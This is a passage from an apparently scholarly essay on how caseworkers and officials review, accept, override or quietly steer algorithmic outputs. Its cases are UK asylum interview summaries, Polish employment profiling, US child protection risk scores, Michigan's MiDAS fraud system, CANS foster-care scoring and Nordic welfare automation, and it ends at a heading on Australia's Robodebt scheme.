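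Suppose an applicant, Samira, tells the interviewer that soldiers came to her house in March, then realises that the interpreter has confused two months and corrects the date to May. A summary might report that she "gave two different dates for the incident". This is accurate and does not recommend a refusal, but it gives the caseworker a reason to doubt her that the transcript would have removed. Another summary might give only the May date, and this doubt would not arise.

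Johari (2026) distinguishes this from a search engine, which finds existing text. A language model condenses testimony into new text, and so selects what to leave out. Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) calls the policy tool's answers "summaries of summaries", because the country notes it searches already condense longer reports. The group's *AI in Asylum Decisions* (2026) objects that a human signature on the final decision does not solve the problem, since the tools have already shaped the information the human sees.

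A caseworker can guard against this by reading the transcript, but that takes the time the summary is supposed to save. The Home Office tested both tools in small pilots between May and December 2024. The Electronic Immigration Network, a legal information service, reported that the summaries saved 23 minutes per case and the search tool 37 minutes, with no apparent effect on the quality of decisions. The summaries did not include references to the transcript, so a caseworker checking Samira's two dates would have had to look through the interview for them, which could easily have taken the 23 minutes saved.

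The pilot also tested the summaries under favourable conditions, because the Home Office removed the 9 percent it found to be inaccurate or incomplete. The finding about decision quality therefore does not cover what caseworkers do with a bad summary. Even with those summaries removed, 23 percent of caseworkers were not fully confident in the summaries, while 5 percent lacked confidence in the search tool's accuracy.

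Since the tool was fully introduced, hardly anyone has been removing faulty summaries. Home Office specialists checked 203 summaries between April and July 2026, about 0.3 percent of an estimated 70,000 cases. The Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports that 22 percent failed a first assessment, and that 30 of the 56 summaries examined at a second stage also failed. If 22 percent of all summaries had the same faults, about 15,000 applicants would be affected.

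That estimate could be far off. The Home Office has not explained how it chose the 203 summaries or what counted as a failure, and the specialists may have applied a stricter standard than the pilot did. Failed summaries also did not necessarily lead to wrong decisions. Checking whether they did would require comparing the decisions based on them with the transcripts, and the Home Office has published no such comparison. There is even less evidence about the search tool because testing had stopped, as a minister confirmed in August 2026.

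It is also uncertain whether the tools still save time. Open Rights Group calculated that monthly initial asylum decisions since April 2026 were about 42 percent lower than in the same period of 2025, and that the average wait between interview and decision had risen by 29 percent. Staffing, policy and the mix of cases may explain this, so it does not prove that the summaries slowed anyone down. But the time savings in the pilot have not shown up in the overall figures.

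Applicants cannot easily catch the errors. Illingworth (2026) points out in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* that they are allowed to correct the record of their interview but never see the summary. The Home Office does not tell them that it used one. Samira could read the transcript, find her correction in it and assume that the caseworker had read it too.

An error is easier to find when it appears in the refusal letter. Betty de G.'s *Une Marocaine demande l'asile, Londres lui oppose un rapport fantôme* (2026) describes a Moroccan woman and her child whom the Home Office refused asylum, citing an official note as evidence that they could safely return. A senior judge found that the note had probably never existed. Nobody has established that either tool produced the reference, and officials can cite the wrong document without using software. The judge could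 discover the mistake because the refusal named its source. A misleading sentence in a summary may influence the caseworker without appearing in the decision.

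## How often caseworkers depart from the system's answer

The Home Office has not published how often caseworkers reject IPIC's recommendations, but researchers have studied the same behaviour in other agencies, with widely differing results. Polish caseworkers hardly ever changed the profile the software recommended for an unemployed person, while child protection workers in one American county mostly kept to their own view, whatever the risk score.

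### The Polish employment offices

Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022) used interviews, documents and statistics in *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, and report that Polish caseworkers changed the profile the software assigned in fewer than 4 percent of cases. Many caseworkers were critical of the software but still did not override it, so the low rate does not necessarily mean they trusted it.

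Caseworkers rarely changed the system's answer partly because they had to justify each change. The ministry analysed their reasons in a 2014 report, so a caseworker could expect someone in Warsaw to read them. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska also discuss electronic surveillance of staff, how local managers passed on an ambiguous national policy, and working conditions in the offices. Caseworkers differed in how much responsibility they took for the decision. Some worked around the software instead of openly overriding it, for example by adjusting the answers they entered, so the 4 percent figure understates how often caseworkers disagreed with it.

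Earlier research mostly looked for the cause in officials' psychology, such as automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other available evidence contradicts it. *How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025) argues that this leaves out the setting in which officials work, and identifies policy, organisational, professional and technological influences on their oversight. Training on automation bias might help officials who trust the computer too much, though it would do little for those who already think a profile is wrong but have a long queue and a manager who dislikes corrections.

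The Polish research cannot show how much each influence contributed, because every office used the same software under the same law, and no group of offices let caseworkers change a profile without giving a reason.

### What an override rate can reveal

A low override rate is ambiguous, as a high acceptance rate in IPIC would be. Suppose the software in one office is wrong about 4 people in every 100, and the caseworkers correct all 4 errors. In another office it is wrong about 40 in every 100, and the caseworkers correct only 4. Both offices report an override rate of 4 percent.

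The rate does set a limit on how many errors the officials can have caught. Suppose that a system makes N recommendations, that a share e of them are wrong, and that officials override a share o. There are then e × N wrong recommendations and o × N overrides. One override can correct at most one wrong recommendation, so officials cannot have corrected more than o × N of them. Dividing by the number of wrong recommendations gives

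share of errors caught ≤ (o × N) / (e × N) = o / e

If 10 of every 100 recommendations are wrong and officials change 4 of the 100, at least 6 of the 10 wrong recommendations become decisions.

| Share of recommendations that are wrong | Most that officials can catch by changing 4 percent |
|---|---|
| 2% | All of them |
| 5% | 80% |
| 10% | 40% |
| 20% | 20% |
| 40% | 10% |

Officials reach the limit only if every override corrects an error. Suppose the system gives 100 of 1,000 people the wrong recommendation, and officials override 40 recommendations. If a quarter of those overrides replace correct recommendations, the officials correct 30 errors and introduce 10, leaving 80 people with the wrong result. The review then reduces errors by a fifth, when it would have reduced them by two-fifths if all 40 overrides had corrected errors. With three profiles to choose from, a caseworker could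 also replace one wrong profile with another.

Nobody can complete the calculation for Poland, because the designers never properly tested the formula and e is therefore unknown. The lists of answers lacked some options, which suggests that mistakes were common, though a missing option would not always have changed the profile. If one profile in five was wrong, open overrides corrected at most a fifth of the errors.

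The limit is most useful when an agency offers human review as the safeguard for a system it knows is inaccurate. If an agency admits that a quarter of its fraud alerts are false and its staff dismiss 5 percent of all alerts, then at least four out of five false alerts pass review. A high override rate does not prove that staff can tell errors from correct answers, because officials who rejected half of the recommendations at random would catch about half of the errors and also overturn about half of the correct answers.

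### Child protection teams in Douglas County

In Douglas County, Colorado, teams of child protection workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. The county introduced a tool that scores each report from 1 to 20 for the risk that the authorities will remove the child from home within two years. Children with a score of 20 had a 35 percent chance of removal, compared with less than 5 percent for those with a score below 9. The tool uses 460 items from child welfare and benefits records, but nothing from the new report.

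As part of a larger trial, the county randomly decided which teams could see the score, and it agreed to film the meetings. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed transcripts of 41 meetings about 207 reports. The transcripts show what the workers said to each other when a score appeared, which most researchers have to reconstruct from interviews or final decisions.

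The teams spent about 12 minutes on a report. They went through the family's history and the new allegation, discussed them and reached a view. The teams in the trial group opened the score only after that. If it matched their view, they moved on, and the researchers never saw anyone question a matching score. Scores in the middle of the scale did not help them. One worker called a 12 "a very neutral number for me". The screen also showed the percentage of children removed at each score, which would have explained what a 12 meant, but the teams discussed only the score.

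When the score contradicted them, the workers usually looked for a fault in the tool. One guessed a score of 8, heard that it was 15, asked about the family's history and decided to "stick with 8". They argued that the tool gave too much weight to old records or to particular risks such as alcohol, and that it lacked context. Some of these criticisms were sound. For example, the tool could not take account of an injury that a child had suffered the day before, because it could not use information from the new report.

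Other explanations were weaker. Workers assumed that a parent's criminal record would raise the score, although the model did not use such records, and some admitted they had not read the training material. One team decided not to investigate a suspected neglect case that scored 19. A worker noted that the boy was not malnourished and did get soap, "even if it's small pieces". That may have been a fair reading of the report, but it shows how easily a team can justify keeping a decision it has already made.

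Eiermann and colleagues found only two decisions that changed because of a score. In one, the team had decided not to investigate an allegation of physical abuse, saw a score of 16 and reconsidered because the evidence was unclear. In the other, a score of 20 led the team to alert colleagues who were already looking into the family. Only some of the 207 reports went to teams that could see the score, so the rate of changed decisions is not 2 in 207.

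The researchers also tested whether teams were more likely to investigate reports with higher scores and found that they were not (coefficient −0.02, standard error 0.04, p = 0.72). This result alone would not prove that the teams ignored the scores, because the score and the team's judgment rested partly on different information. The conversations are better evidence, but they come from one county soon after it introduced the tool. The workers also knew that researchers were filming them, which may have made them argue their cases more fully than usual.

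The larger trial that Eiermann and colleagues cite also suggests a small effect in one direction. Workers with access to the score were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk reports but no less likely to dismiss low-risk ones. A worker who dismisses a report with a score of 20 has to consider what will happen if the child is later hurt.

### A county where only the morning teams saw the score

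Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, studied a similar tool in a large county in the western United States. The county began using it on 16 December 2021, but a technical fault in its case management system meant that teams could see the score only in morning sessions. Afternoon teams did the same work without it. Staff signed up for sessions to fit their own schedules, so the fault created something close to an experiment.

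The researchers had about 130,000 records from October 2020 to September 2023, each linking a child to a report, and used 6,845 of them in their main calculations. They conclude that the score made teams less likely to investigate low-risk reports, and that when teams did act on such reports, they more often chose an informal assessment over a formal investigation. The share of reports that teams took further fell by 7 to 13 percentage points more for low-risk reports than for very-low-risk ones, depending on which other factors the researchers controlled for. The statistical evidence for the lowest estimate is weak. They found no clear change for high-risk reports, and the effects faded over time.

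This is the reverse of the pattern in Douglas County, where the score made a slight difference to high-risk reports. Differences in study design may explain some of the disagreement. Douglas County assigned the score at random, whereas this study compared morning and afternoon teams, which saw somewhat different reports. Medical staff, for example, made a larger share of the afternoon reports. The paper's abstract describes comparing both groups before and after the launch, but Haim and Vaithianathan acknowledge in their discussion of limitations that unreliable timestamps ruled this out. In the wider set of 12,243 records after the launch, morning teams took 48 percent of reports further and afternoon teams 37 percent, the opposite of what we would expect if the score mainly spared families an investigation. The result for low-risk reports is therefore suggestive at best.

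The screen also showed a colour, from green to red. Haim and Vaithianathan compared reports that had almost the same risk but fell on either side of a line between two colours. At most of the lines, the change of colour made no difference. But teams were more likely to take a report further and to open a formal investigation if it fell just on the red side of the line between orange and red. The county had not told staff what to do about a red score, so whoever drew that line had some influence, perhaps unintentionally, over which families faced an investigation.

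Use of the tool seems to have increased while its effect declined. Staff may have learned which kinds of families get high scores and begun to anticipate them, or they may have opened the score because they were supposed to and then disregarded it. The two explanations would look the same in the data, but in the first case the tool would still be influencing decisions.

The child protection workers clearly did not defer to the computer, but no one has shown that their departures from its score were mostly right. Haim and Vaithianathan calculate that following the score would have predicted removals over the next two years better than the staff's decisions did. That comparison is somewhat unfair to the staff, whose legal task was to decide whether the new report described serious danger, not to predict removals. Vaithianathan also works at the Auckland research centre that helped develop the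 Douglas County tool.

There is some evidence that a score can help even when staff are free to ignore it. Grimon and Mills's *Better Together?* (2025) reports a randomised trial of a child protection tool in another agency. According to Haim and Vaithianathan's summary, the tool made the agency's interventions more accurate, reduced the injuries that hospitals recorded, and narrowed racial and economic disparities. For the tool to have had these effects, workers must have taken some notice of it.

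Haim and Vaithianathan describe a dilemma for agencies. If staff are free to disregard a tool, it may have little effect, but to give it more effect, the agency has to push staff to follow it. They suggest one option, which is to presume that every high-risk report needs investigation unless the team overrides that presumption and explains why. They expect this to keep humans involved and guard against errors in the model. The Polish offices had much the same rule, with a default answer and a required reason for any departure, and caseworkers departed from it less than 4 percent of the time. A team of child protection workers might be more willing to override the default than a lone caseworker with a queue, but an agency that adopted this rule should still expect the number of overrides to fall.

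### Experiments on automation bias

Experimenters can isolate the machine's influence, which is difficult in field studies, by giving people the same advice and changing only its supposed source. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022) did this in three experiments in the Netherlands, reported in *Human-AI interactions in public sector decision-making*. They tested for automation bias and for what they call selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype.

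In the first experiment, 605 participants received a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with other information that gave them reason to doubt it. They were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. A second experiment, with 904 participants, had the same result. Its participants also showed selective adherence, meaning they followed advice more often when it matched a stereotype about a group, whether it came from an algorithm or a person. In the third experiment, 1,345 civil servants neither favored the algorithm over the expert nor showed selective adherence. This experiment took place shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest had made officials more alert to discrimination.

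These results count against the idea that officials are especially prone to defer to computers. They do not show that officials catch bad advice, because people may defer to experts just as much. Participants reading invented cases also have no queue or manager, and do not have to defend an override to a ministry. If the Polish account is right, these pressures are what keep overrides low.

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova's *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) cites studies in which complex tasks and time pressure increased over-reliance on decision support, while having to account to others for one's decisions reduced it. It also describes the opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, in which people reject advice that would have improved their decisions. The Douglas County teams may have shown some algorithm aversion.

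### Decisions that software covers only in part

How often caseworkers depart from the system's answer depends on how much of the task the software covers, as well as on the official's accountability and time pressure. Groothuis and Svensson found this in the Dutch study that led Bovens and Zouridis to suspect that partial automation might be the worst arrangement. *Applying ICTs in Juridical Decision-making bij Government Agencies in The Netherlands* (Groothuis, 2006) describes the study, which took place in one municipality where officials used an expert system to decide applications for social assistance. The researchers drew 30 decisions at random from the 1,145 made on first applications in 1999 and checked each file against the legal requirements.

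They found 25 errors. Only one involved a task that the program fully supported, and an official had probably caused it by typing in a wrong answer. Eight involved tasks that the program did not support, and the other 16 involved tasks that it partly supported. In 11 of those 16, the program had drafted a letter with incomplete reasons or a calculation that left out important steps. Officials could have corrected the text in a word processor before sending it, but did not.

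The remaining five errors affected what the municipality decided. The law required officials to consider certain circumstances before imposing a sanction. The program supplied draft text for the sanction but no questions about those circumstances, and the officials skipped that step. The draft looked like a finished decision, and nothing on the screen showed that they still had to consider the circumstances.

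These are counts of errors, not error rates. A typical decision may have involved many more partly supported tasks than unsupported ones, so 16 errors against 8 may be weak evidence of which kind is riskier. Thirty files from one office are also a small sample. The nature of the mistakes is more convincing evidence, since officials repeatedly sent out faulty text that they could have changed.

Groothuis also examined 200 decisions from a national system for housing assistance, which handled three-quarters of applications without an official. No one read any of its letters before they went out. None of the 200 decisions contained an error of substance, but 16 letters gave incomplete reasons because a few of the standard paragraphs were faulty. This system had an easier task than the municipal one because the rules on housing assistance left no room for judgment. But its letters had the same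 kind of faults as the municipality's, so having an official look at each draft there does not seem to have prevented them.

### Fraud findings in Michigan

Data from the US state of Michigan cover an unusually large number of decisions made with and without staff involvement. From October 2013 to August 2015, the state's unemployment agency used a program called the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to identify benefit fraud and set penalties. The program decided some cases alone and referred others to an investigator. After protests, the state reviewed the cases in which people had not appealed their fraud penalty.

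*Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Talent Investment Agency, 2017) reports that the agency reversed 85 percent of the fraud findings in the 40,195 cases the computer had resolved itself, and 44 percent in the 22,589 cases that had involved an investigator. That makes about 34,000 reversals in the first group and 10,000 in the second. The 93 percent error rate often quoted for the computer comes from an earlier stage, when the state had reviewed 22,427 cases (Associated Press, 2017).

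According to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency, people in most of the reversed cases had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. Intent is a matter of judgment, and a program working from wage records was predictably bad at determining it.

The difference between 85 and 44 percent suggests that investigators helped, but it does not measure how much. The agency did not refer cases at random, so investigators may have received cases with better evidence. The review also covered only people who had received a penalty, so it left out any case that an investigator examined and dropped. The override rate is therefore unknown, and investigators may have stopped many other false accusations.

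The figures show that the error rate could be very high even when a person was involved. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's interim report, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), states that by May 2017 the state had reviewed 14,454 of the cases with some staff involvement and reversed 6,872 of them. In 72 percent of the reversals, the original finding came from averaging a person's wages over a whole quarter.

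In an invented example, Renee earns 6,500 dollars in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter, then loses her job and claims unemployment benefits for the other eight. Her employer reports the correct total for the quarter, but not the weeks in which she earned it. Spread evenly, the total comes to 500 dollars a week, so Renee appears to have worked during the weeks she claimed benefits, even though she did nothing wrong.

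An investigator who checked Renee's case against the agency's data would have found the same 500 dollars. Averaging was the agency's practice until the US Department of Labor disallowed it, so an investigator who used it was not being careless. Without the reversals that involved averaging, the reversal rate among these cases would have been about 13 percent instead of 47.5 percent. Some of the averaged cases may have been fraud, because the agency reversed them unless the employer supplied weekly figures, and many employers did not.

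Another 15 percent of the reversals came from new information the agency got by contacting the claimant, which an investigator could have done the first time, at least in principle. In August 2015 the agency stopped letting the computer decide fraud cases alone, and trained staff have made these findings since then. Staff would probably do better at judging intent and contacting people, but they could not have helped Renee as long as the agency kept averaging wages.

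### When officials do depart from the output

Several differences could explain why the Polish caseworkers rarely departed from the software and the Douglas County teams often did. The American workers formed their own view before they saw the score, and they had information that the model lacked. They worked in groups, so anyone who doubted the score could discuss it with colleagues. The score also did not prescribe a decision, and ignoring it required no extra work. In Poland, a single caseworker entered the answers, the software returned a profile, and the caseworker had to give a reason only for changing it.

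Time pressure seems to matter less than one might expect. The Douglas County teams had only about 12 minutes to decide on each report about a child's safety, but they saw the score after they had done the work, so agreeing with it would not have saved them time. A caseworker who gets the recommendation first can save time by accepting it, which may be why the Dutch officials left the faulty drafts unchanged.

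The most important of these conditions is probably that officials have their own information, because without it they have no basis for disagreement. The agency must also let them act on it. A Michigan investigator might have learned from Renee when she had stopped working, but that would have helped Renee only if the investigator could disregard the averaged wages.

No study has varied these conditions one at a time, and the agencies also differed in their law, staff and stakes. The comparison is still a reasonable guide to where to look for nominal review. IPIC resembles the Polish system more than the Colorado one, since its caseworkers start from a recommendation and must explain their decision only when they reject it.

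## The judgment caseworkers keep: data entry, workarounds and repair

Override rates measure only what caseworkers do after the software produces a result. Before that, someone usually has to question the citizen, decide what the replies mean and type them in. This work can take a good deal of judgment, which is the best argument against the claim that frontline discretion disappears.

### Curtailment and enablement

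In *Street-Level Bureaucracy and E-Government*, Buffat (2015) reviewed the then small literature on how technology affects frontline work and distinguished two views. According to the curtailment thesis, technology reduces or removes officials' discretion. According to the enablement thesis, it gives officials and citizens more resources. For example, an official who can call up a claimant's full history in seconds may have better grounds for making an exception than one who had to send for a paper file.

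The same system may give an official more information but fewer permitted answers. Officials may also ignore much of that information. Paraciani and Rizza (2025) found that digital tools gave frontline staff more information about people's situations, but that staff used the tools only in part and preferred to deal with clients in the traditional way.

Jorna and Wagenaar concluded in 2007 that computerisation conceals discretion rather than removing it. De Boer and Raaphorst (2021), in *Automation and discretion*, cite this work as evidence that officials still use discretion in digitised offices. If Jorna and Wagenaar are right, officials can make choices that affect the outcome even when an agency's records show them following the system at every step.

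### Steering the result through the answers

Caseworkers in Polish employment offices formally changed fewer than 4 percent of profiles, but Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska show in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that they could hardly avoid using judgment in the interviews that produced them. The ministry advised caseworkers to hide the questionnaire and the possible answers, in case people gave false answers to get services. The caseworker therefore asked an open question, listened to the answer, and picked the closest option on the screen.

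The way a caseworker asked a question could affect the answer. Some caseworkers read the official wording aloud, and others translated it into everyday language. One experienced counsellor said she had to "steer" the conversation when she asked what people were ready to do to improve their chances, because so few understood the question. Caseworkers were in effect helping people fill in a form, and how much help people got depended on who interviewed them.

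Caseworkers could also skip a question if they thought they knew the answer. In 2015, 69 percent of interviews took four minutes at most, which allows about 15 seconds for each of the 16 questions, so caseworkers probably skipped some. Some answers came with conditions the software could not record. A person might agree to commute three hours a day if the pay were good enough, and the caseworker had to decide whether that counted as readiness.

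Homelessness was not on the list of obstacles to finding work, and caseworkers dealt with this in different ways. One chose "too much competition" if the person's only problem seemed to be the lack of an address, and poor "self-presentation" if the problem was hygiene. Another asked further questions until the person mentioned an obstacle on the list, such as poor health. A third approach was to make sure that a homeless person ended up in profile III, whatever the score.

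An invented case shows how much one such choice could matter. In the simpler version of the scoring that Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska describe, profile III begins above 59 points. Marek has 56 points from his other answers. His caseworker asks whether he expects to find work on his own, and he replies, "Not without your help." One option is that he has no chance and the office should find him work, which scores 7 and would put him in profile III. Another is that he has a chance but needs support, which scores 0 and would leave him below the cutoff.

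56 + 7 = 63, profile III

56 + 0 = 56, profile II

Either option is a fair reading of what Marek said. Choosing the first puts him in profile III and cuts him off from regular training, but it would not appear in the ministry's statistics as a departure from the software's answer. A caseworker who did not know how the options were scored could have done this by accident, while one who did know might have thought it a favour, because profile III came with unconditional health insurance.

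Caseworkers also made choices after the software assigned a profile. In exceptional cases, the law allowed offices to give people in profile I some of the help reserved for profile II. One manager told staff to use this exception for motivated clients, because they would improve the office's success rate and bring in bonuses. The manager called it "picking raisins". Staff in one office met some people in profile II every week, and some in profile III only twice a year.

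Elsewhere, officials influence which cases leave the automated process, as the Dutch benefits officials did when they marked parents for "deviating treatment".

### A survey of Dutch inspectors

De Boer and Raaphorst tried to measure how automation affects frontline officials. They surveyed inspectors at the Dutch food and consumer product safety authority in the autumn of 2018, when the authority was introducing a system called INSPECT. Inspectors entered what they had observed, and the system produced a verdict, which could include a fine. Inspectors needed a supervisor's permission to depart from the verdict. Of the 549 inspectors who completed the survey, 82 worked with INSPECT.

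The survey measured three aspects of how inspectors enforce the rules. A "legal" style means applying rules strictly and stressing sanctions. "Facilitation" means explaining the rules and weighing mitigating circumstances. "Accommodation" means taking account of other people's views, such as those of fellow inspectors. De Boer and Raaphorst expected INSPECT to make inspectors feel less free, and this feeling to lead them to a more legal style with less facilitation and accommodation.

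The inspectors who used INSPECT reported slightly less discretion (a standardised coefficient of −0.086, where 0 means no relationship). They were also somewhat more legal in style (0.097) and, contrary to expectation, more accommodating (0.109). INSPECT had no clear effect on facilitation.

But the loss of perceived discretion did not explain the change in style. To estimate how much of the effect on accommodation ran through perceived discretion, one multiplies the two links in the chain. Automation lowered perceived discretion, and inspectors who perceived more discretion were more accommodating (0.124):

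−0.086 × 0.124 ≈ −0.011

This is close to zero and opposite in sign to the effect the survey found. De Boer and Raaphorst suggest that the system may have influenced inspectors directly, because entering observations in a set format directs attention to rules and routines. Inspectors could then become stricter without feeling less free.

These results are tentative. Only the effect on legal style is statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level, while the effects on accommodation and perceived discretion are significant at 10 percent. The survey took place only once, so the inspectors who used INSPECT may have differed from their colleagues before they started using it. The survey measured perceived discretion with a single statement, that working with the intervention policy "feels like a harness", which is not specifically about the software. INSPECT was also new, and the government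 stopped its development in April 2019 because of its cost and poor project management.

The survey is still a useful warning against relying on what officials say about their own freedom, because the inspectors' style changed for reasons largely unrelated to how free they felt.

### Repair work in an American child welfare agency

Caseworkers sometimes change the inputs because they think the system would otherwise produce a bad decision. Saxena and Guha (2023), in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare*, call this "repair work". Their two-year study of a private non-profit agency that provides child welfare services for the state of Wisconsin included 20 interviews with staff and observation of 80 team meetings. The original claim about system-level bureaucracy doesn't cover this kind of social work, but the study shows what staff can do with a system they have to use.

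The system came from the Child and Adolescent Needs and Strengths (CANS) questionnaire, which has 104 items. Its designers meant it to help the people involved in a case discuss what a foster child needed. Policymakers later used the answers to calculate which mental health services the child should get, what level of foster home the child should live in, and how much the state should pay the foster parents. Caseworkers fill in the questionnaire every six months with information from the foster parents.

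CANS covers a child's behaviour over the past 30 days. One child at the agency had a severe mental health crisis every year around the holidays, and a foster parent had to give up work to provide full-time care. The staff knew the crisis was coming but had no way to enter an expected crisis, so they raised the child's scores in advance.

Payment was a more common reason for changing scores. If good care helped a child improve, the child's recorded needs fell, and so did the foster parents' pay. One supervisor complained that committed foster parents were getting half as much as others who put in no effort. Good foster homes were scarce, and repeated moves harm children, so caseworkers exaggerated a child's needs to keep a placement going. Experienced staff showed new colleagues how to do this without attracting attention. Some foster parents also pressed for high scores. A family that had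 received $1,500 for one child might demand the same for the next.

Staff also changed scores when they could not follow the recommendation. If CANS recommended a residential centre that had no free places, they adjusted the answers until they could place the child in a group or foster home, even one poorly equipped for the child's needs. A programme director denied that this was gaming the algorithm. She regarded CANS as a policy like any other, which staff interpret and "bend" to make it work for people.

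The repairs also caused problems. Because the same scores determined payment and treatment, a child whose needs a caseworker had exaggerated could end up in unnecessary therapy, which drew on an underfunded service. The records also no longer reliably showed what children needed. If the agency or the state later trained a model on them, it would learn from the exaggerations too.

The agency had also developed its own tool, 7ei, which fits the enablement thesis better. A team meets to score a case in seven areas, such as the child's relationships and the caregivers' capacity. Supervisors track the scores, and a decline can lead to a consultation with a clinical supervisor. The tool does not predict anything or set anyone's pay, which probably explains why Saxena and Guha do not report staff manipulating it. Staff said it helped them think through cases, though courts could still reject their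 recommendations. To use it, the agency had to provide training, expert supervision and regular meetings.

### Social assistance in Sweden and Finland

Nordic research on social assistance, the last-resort payment for people without enough to live on, gives less reason to expect caseworkers to find a way around the system. *Automated Decision-Making and the Transformation of Bureaucratic Discretion* (Putri and Syahrina, 2026) reviews several Swedish studies of robotic process automation, software that carries out the on-screen steps a clerk would otherwise perform. Practitioners in Trelleborg estimated that it did about a third of the decision-making. The municipalities' caseworkers had less direct contact with applicants and so fewer chances to learn about their circumstances. In another municipality, Västerby, some control passed to job coaches, who do not have the same legal power to make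 decisions.

Finnish law gives benefits officials discretion, but they have little information to guide their decisions. In 2017 the national benefits agency, Kela, took over basic social assistance from the municipalities, and by 2022 people were submitting about 80 percent of applications online. If someone refuses work or a training measure without a valid reason, Kela can reduce the payment. Until February 2026 the limit was 20 percent the first time and 40 percent for repeated refusals. The law forbids any reduction that would endanger a dignified life or be unreasonable in the circumstances, so an official has to assess each case.

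In *Challenges for individual assessment in digitalised welfare administration*, Tuomola and Saikkonen (2026) compared six versions of Kela's guidelines. Under the 2018 version, the reduced amount carried over by default into later decisions, although the law allowed a reduction for only two months at a time. By 2021 the guidelines called for "especially careful overall consideration of each case". The August 2023 version put even more emphasis on discretion, but no longer mentioned reductions smaller than the maximum. It also required officials to hear the person's side in writing, whereas previously they could telephone.

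Ada, the British claimant who forgot her interview on the day she was trying to keep her electricity on, might do badly under such a procedure. If she wrote only "I forgot", the official would have no reason to look further, whereas on the telephone the official could ask what had happened that day. She could lose her money if nobody helped her with the form.

Kela's reductions increased markedly in 2023 and in practice followed the fixed percentages. Tuomola and Saikkonen conclude that officials' discretion may be largely symbolic. They studied documents rather than officials at work, so they could have missed quiet exceptions like those in Poland. But a Finnish official who decides from a written application has fewer opportunities to make such exceptions than a caseworker who interviews the person.

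### Differences between sectors

Putri and Syahrina looked for a wider pattern in 21 empirical studies published between 2020 and 2025. Besides curtailment and enablement, they used a third category, continuation, for officials who keep their discretion by adjusting, ignoring or working around the system.

| Sector | Studies | Main effect on officials' discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Social welfare and public health | 13 | Curtailed, with officials handling exceptional cases |
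| Employment services | 4 | Curtailed most strongly |
| Permits, licences and similar administration | 2 | Enabled, partly curtailed |
| Courts | 1 | Enabled, partly curtailed |
| Policing and security | 1 | Continued |

They attribute the differences to how standardised the decisions already were. Employment services sort people into categories, which suits software, while security officials deal with uncertain situations and insist on using their own judgment. This explanation is plausible, but there is little evidence from outside welfare and employment, and the one security study is also among the 13 welfare studies. Within employment services, Portuguese staff kept most of their discretion, apparently because their system was immature and relied on data from 2009 and 2010.

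The label "enabled" is also doubtful for the courts. In the Dutch study behind it, paralegals correctly predicted judges' decisions 67 percent of the time without the system and 48 percent with it. The judges kept the final decision, but the software does not seem to have helped the paralegals preparing their cases.

A more basic problem is that Putri and Syahrina coded discretion as curtailed if officials had become less able to override the system. They put both the Polish employment offices and CANS in that category, yet staff in both cases influenced results through what they entered. The review mentions the manipulation of CANS scores but does not treat it as discretion that survived. Its comparison therefore shows more about officials' open authority than about their actual influence. Staff in a sector where they interview people and enter the answers may have more influence than staff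 in one where they review a finished file, even if neither group often overrides the software.

### Whether hidden discretion protects citizens

Hidden discretion can help a client, as it did the foster child who needed full-time care every winter. But the Polish caseworkers who put homeless people in profile III regardless of their score used the same freedom to exclude them from training. None of these studies counts how often steering helps or harms people. Such a count would be difficult because the records contain only the answers that caseworkers chose to enter.

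Researchers can learn more when staff disagree with a system openly. Saxena and Guha cite a study by Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues of the child protection tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. It found that the tool's recommendations alone would have led to racially biased decisions, and that workers reduced the bias by overriding them. If the workers had quietly changed the inputs instead, researchers could not have compared the tool's recommendations with the workers' decisions, and the tool would have looked fairer than it was.

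The protection is also uneven. Saxena and Guha cite an earlier study in which therapists were more likely than caseworkers to record mental health needs on CANS. Therapists are trained to recognise such needs and earn money from treating them, while caseworkers must arrange more appointments for each need they record. A child's score could therefore depend on who filled in the form. Learning to do child welfare casework takes about two years, and most caseworkers leave within that time.

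Automation may make such skills rarer. AUTO-WELF's *Getting people involved in welfare automation* (2025), which draws on research in eight European countries, reports that many caseworkers are losing expertise in their own field as they adapt to new systems. It also finds that agencies rarely involve caseworkers in designing these systems, so what they learn from repairing individual cases may never reach anyone who could change the software.

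Steering also requires a caseworker to enter the data. When the Dutch Social Insurance Bank awards child benefit automatically, no caseworker interprets an answer. The argument that discretion survives is therefore strong for decision support based on interviews, but much weaker for full automation based on other agencies' records.

Even where caseworkers can influence the result, citizens have no right to make them do it. Unemployed people in Poland could not see which answers their caseworker had ticked, and one told Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska that he had not known he was being profiled. If Marek's caseworker had chosen the answer worth 7 points, Marek could not have appealed against the profile. He could only have hoped that the same caseworker would agree to interview him again.

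## Robodebt: when contesting the output is left to the citizen

Marek could not appeal against his profile, but Australians accused of a debt under the Robodebt scheme could ask for an internal review, go to a tribunal or complain to an ombudsman. Some won, yet the government kept using the same calculation for more than four years and unlawfully demanded money from about 433,000 people.

"Robodebt" is the popular name for a programme to recover overpaid benefits. The Department of Human Services (DHS) ran it through Centrelink, its benefits service, while the Department of Social Services was responsible for policy. A royal commission, a public inquiry with power to compel evidence, reported on the scheme in July 2023. A law blog reproduced the report's overview in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023).

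### From 20,000 reviews a year to 20,000 notices a week

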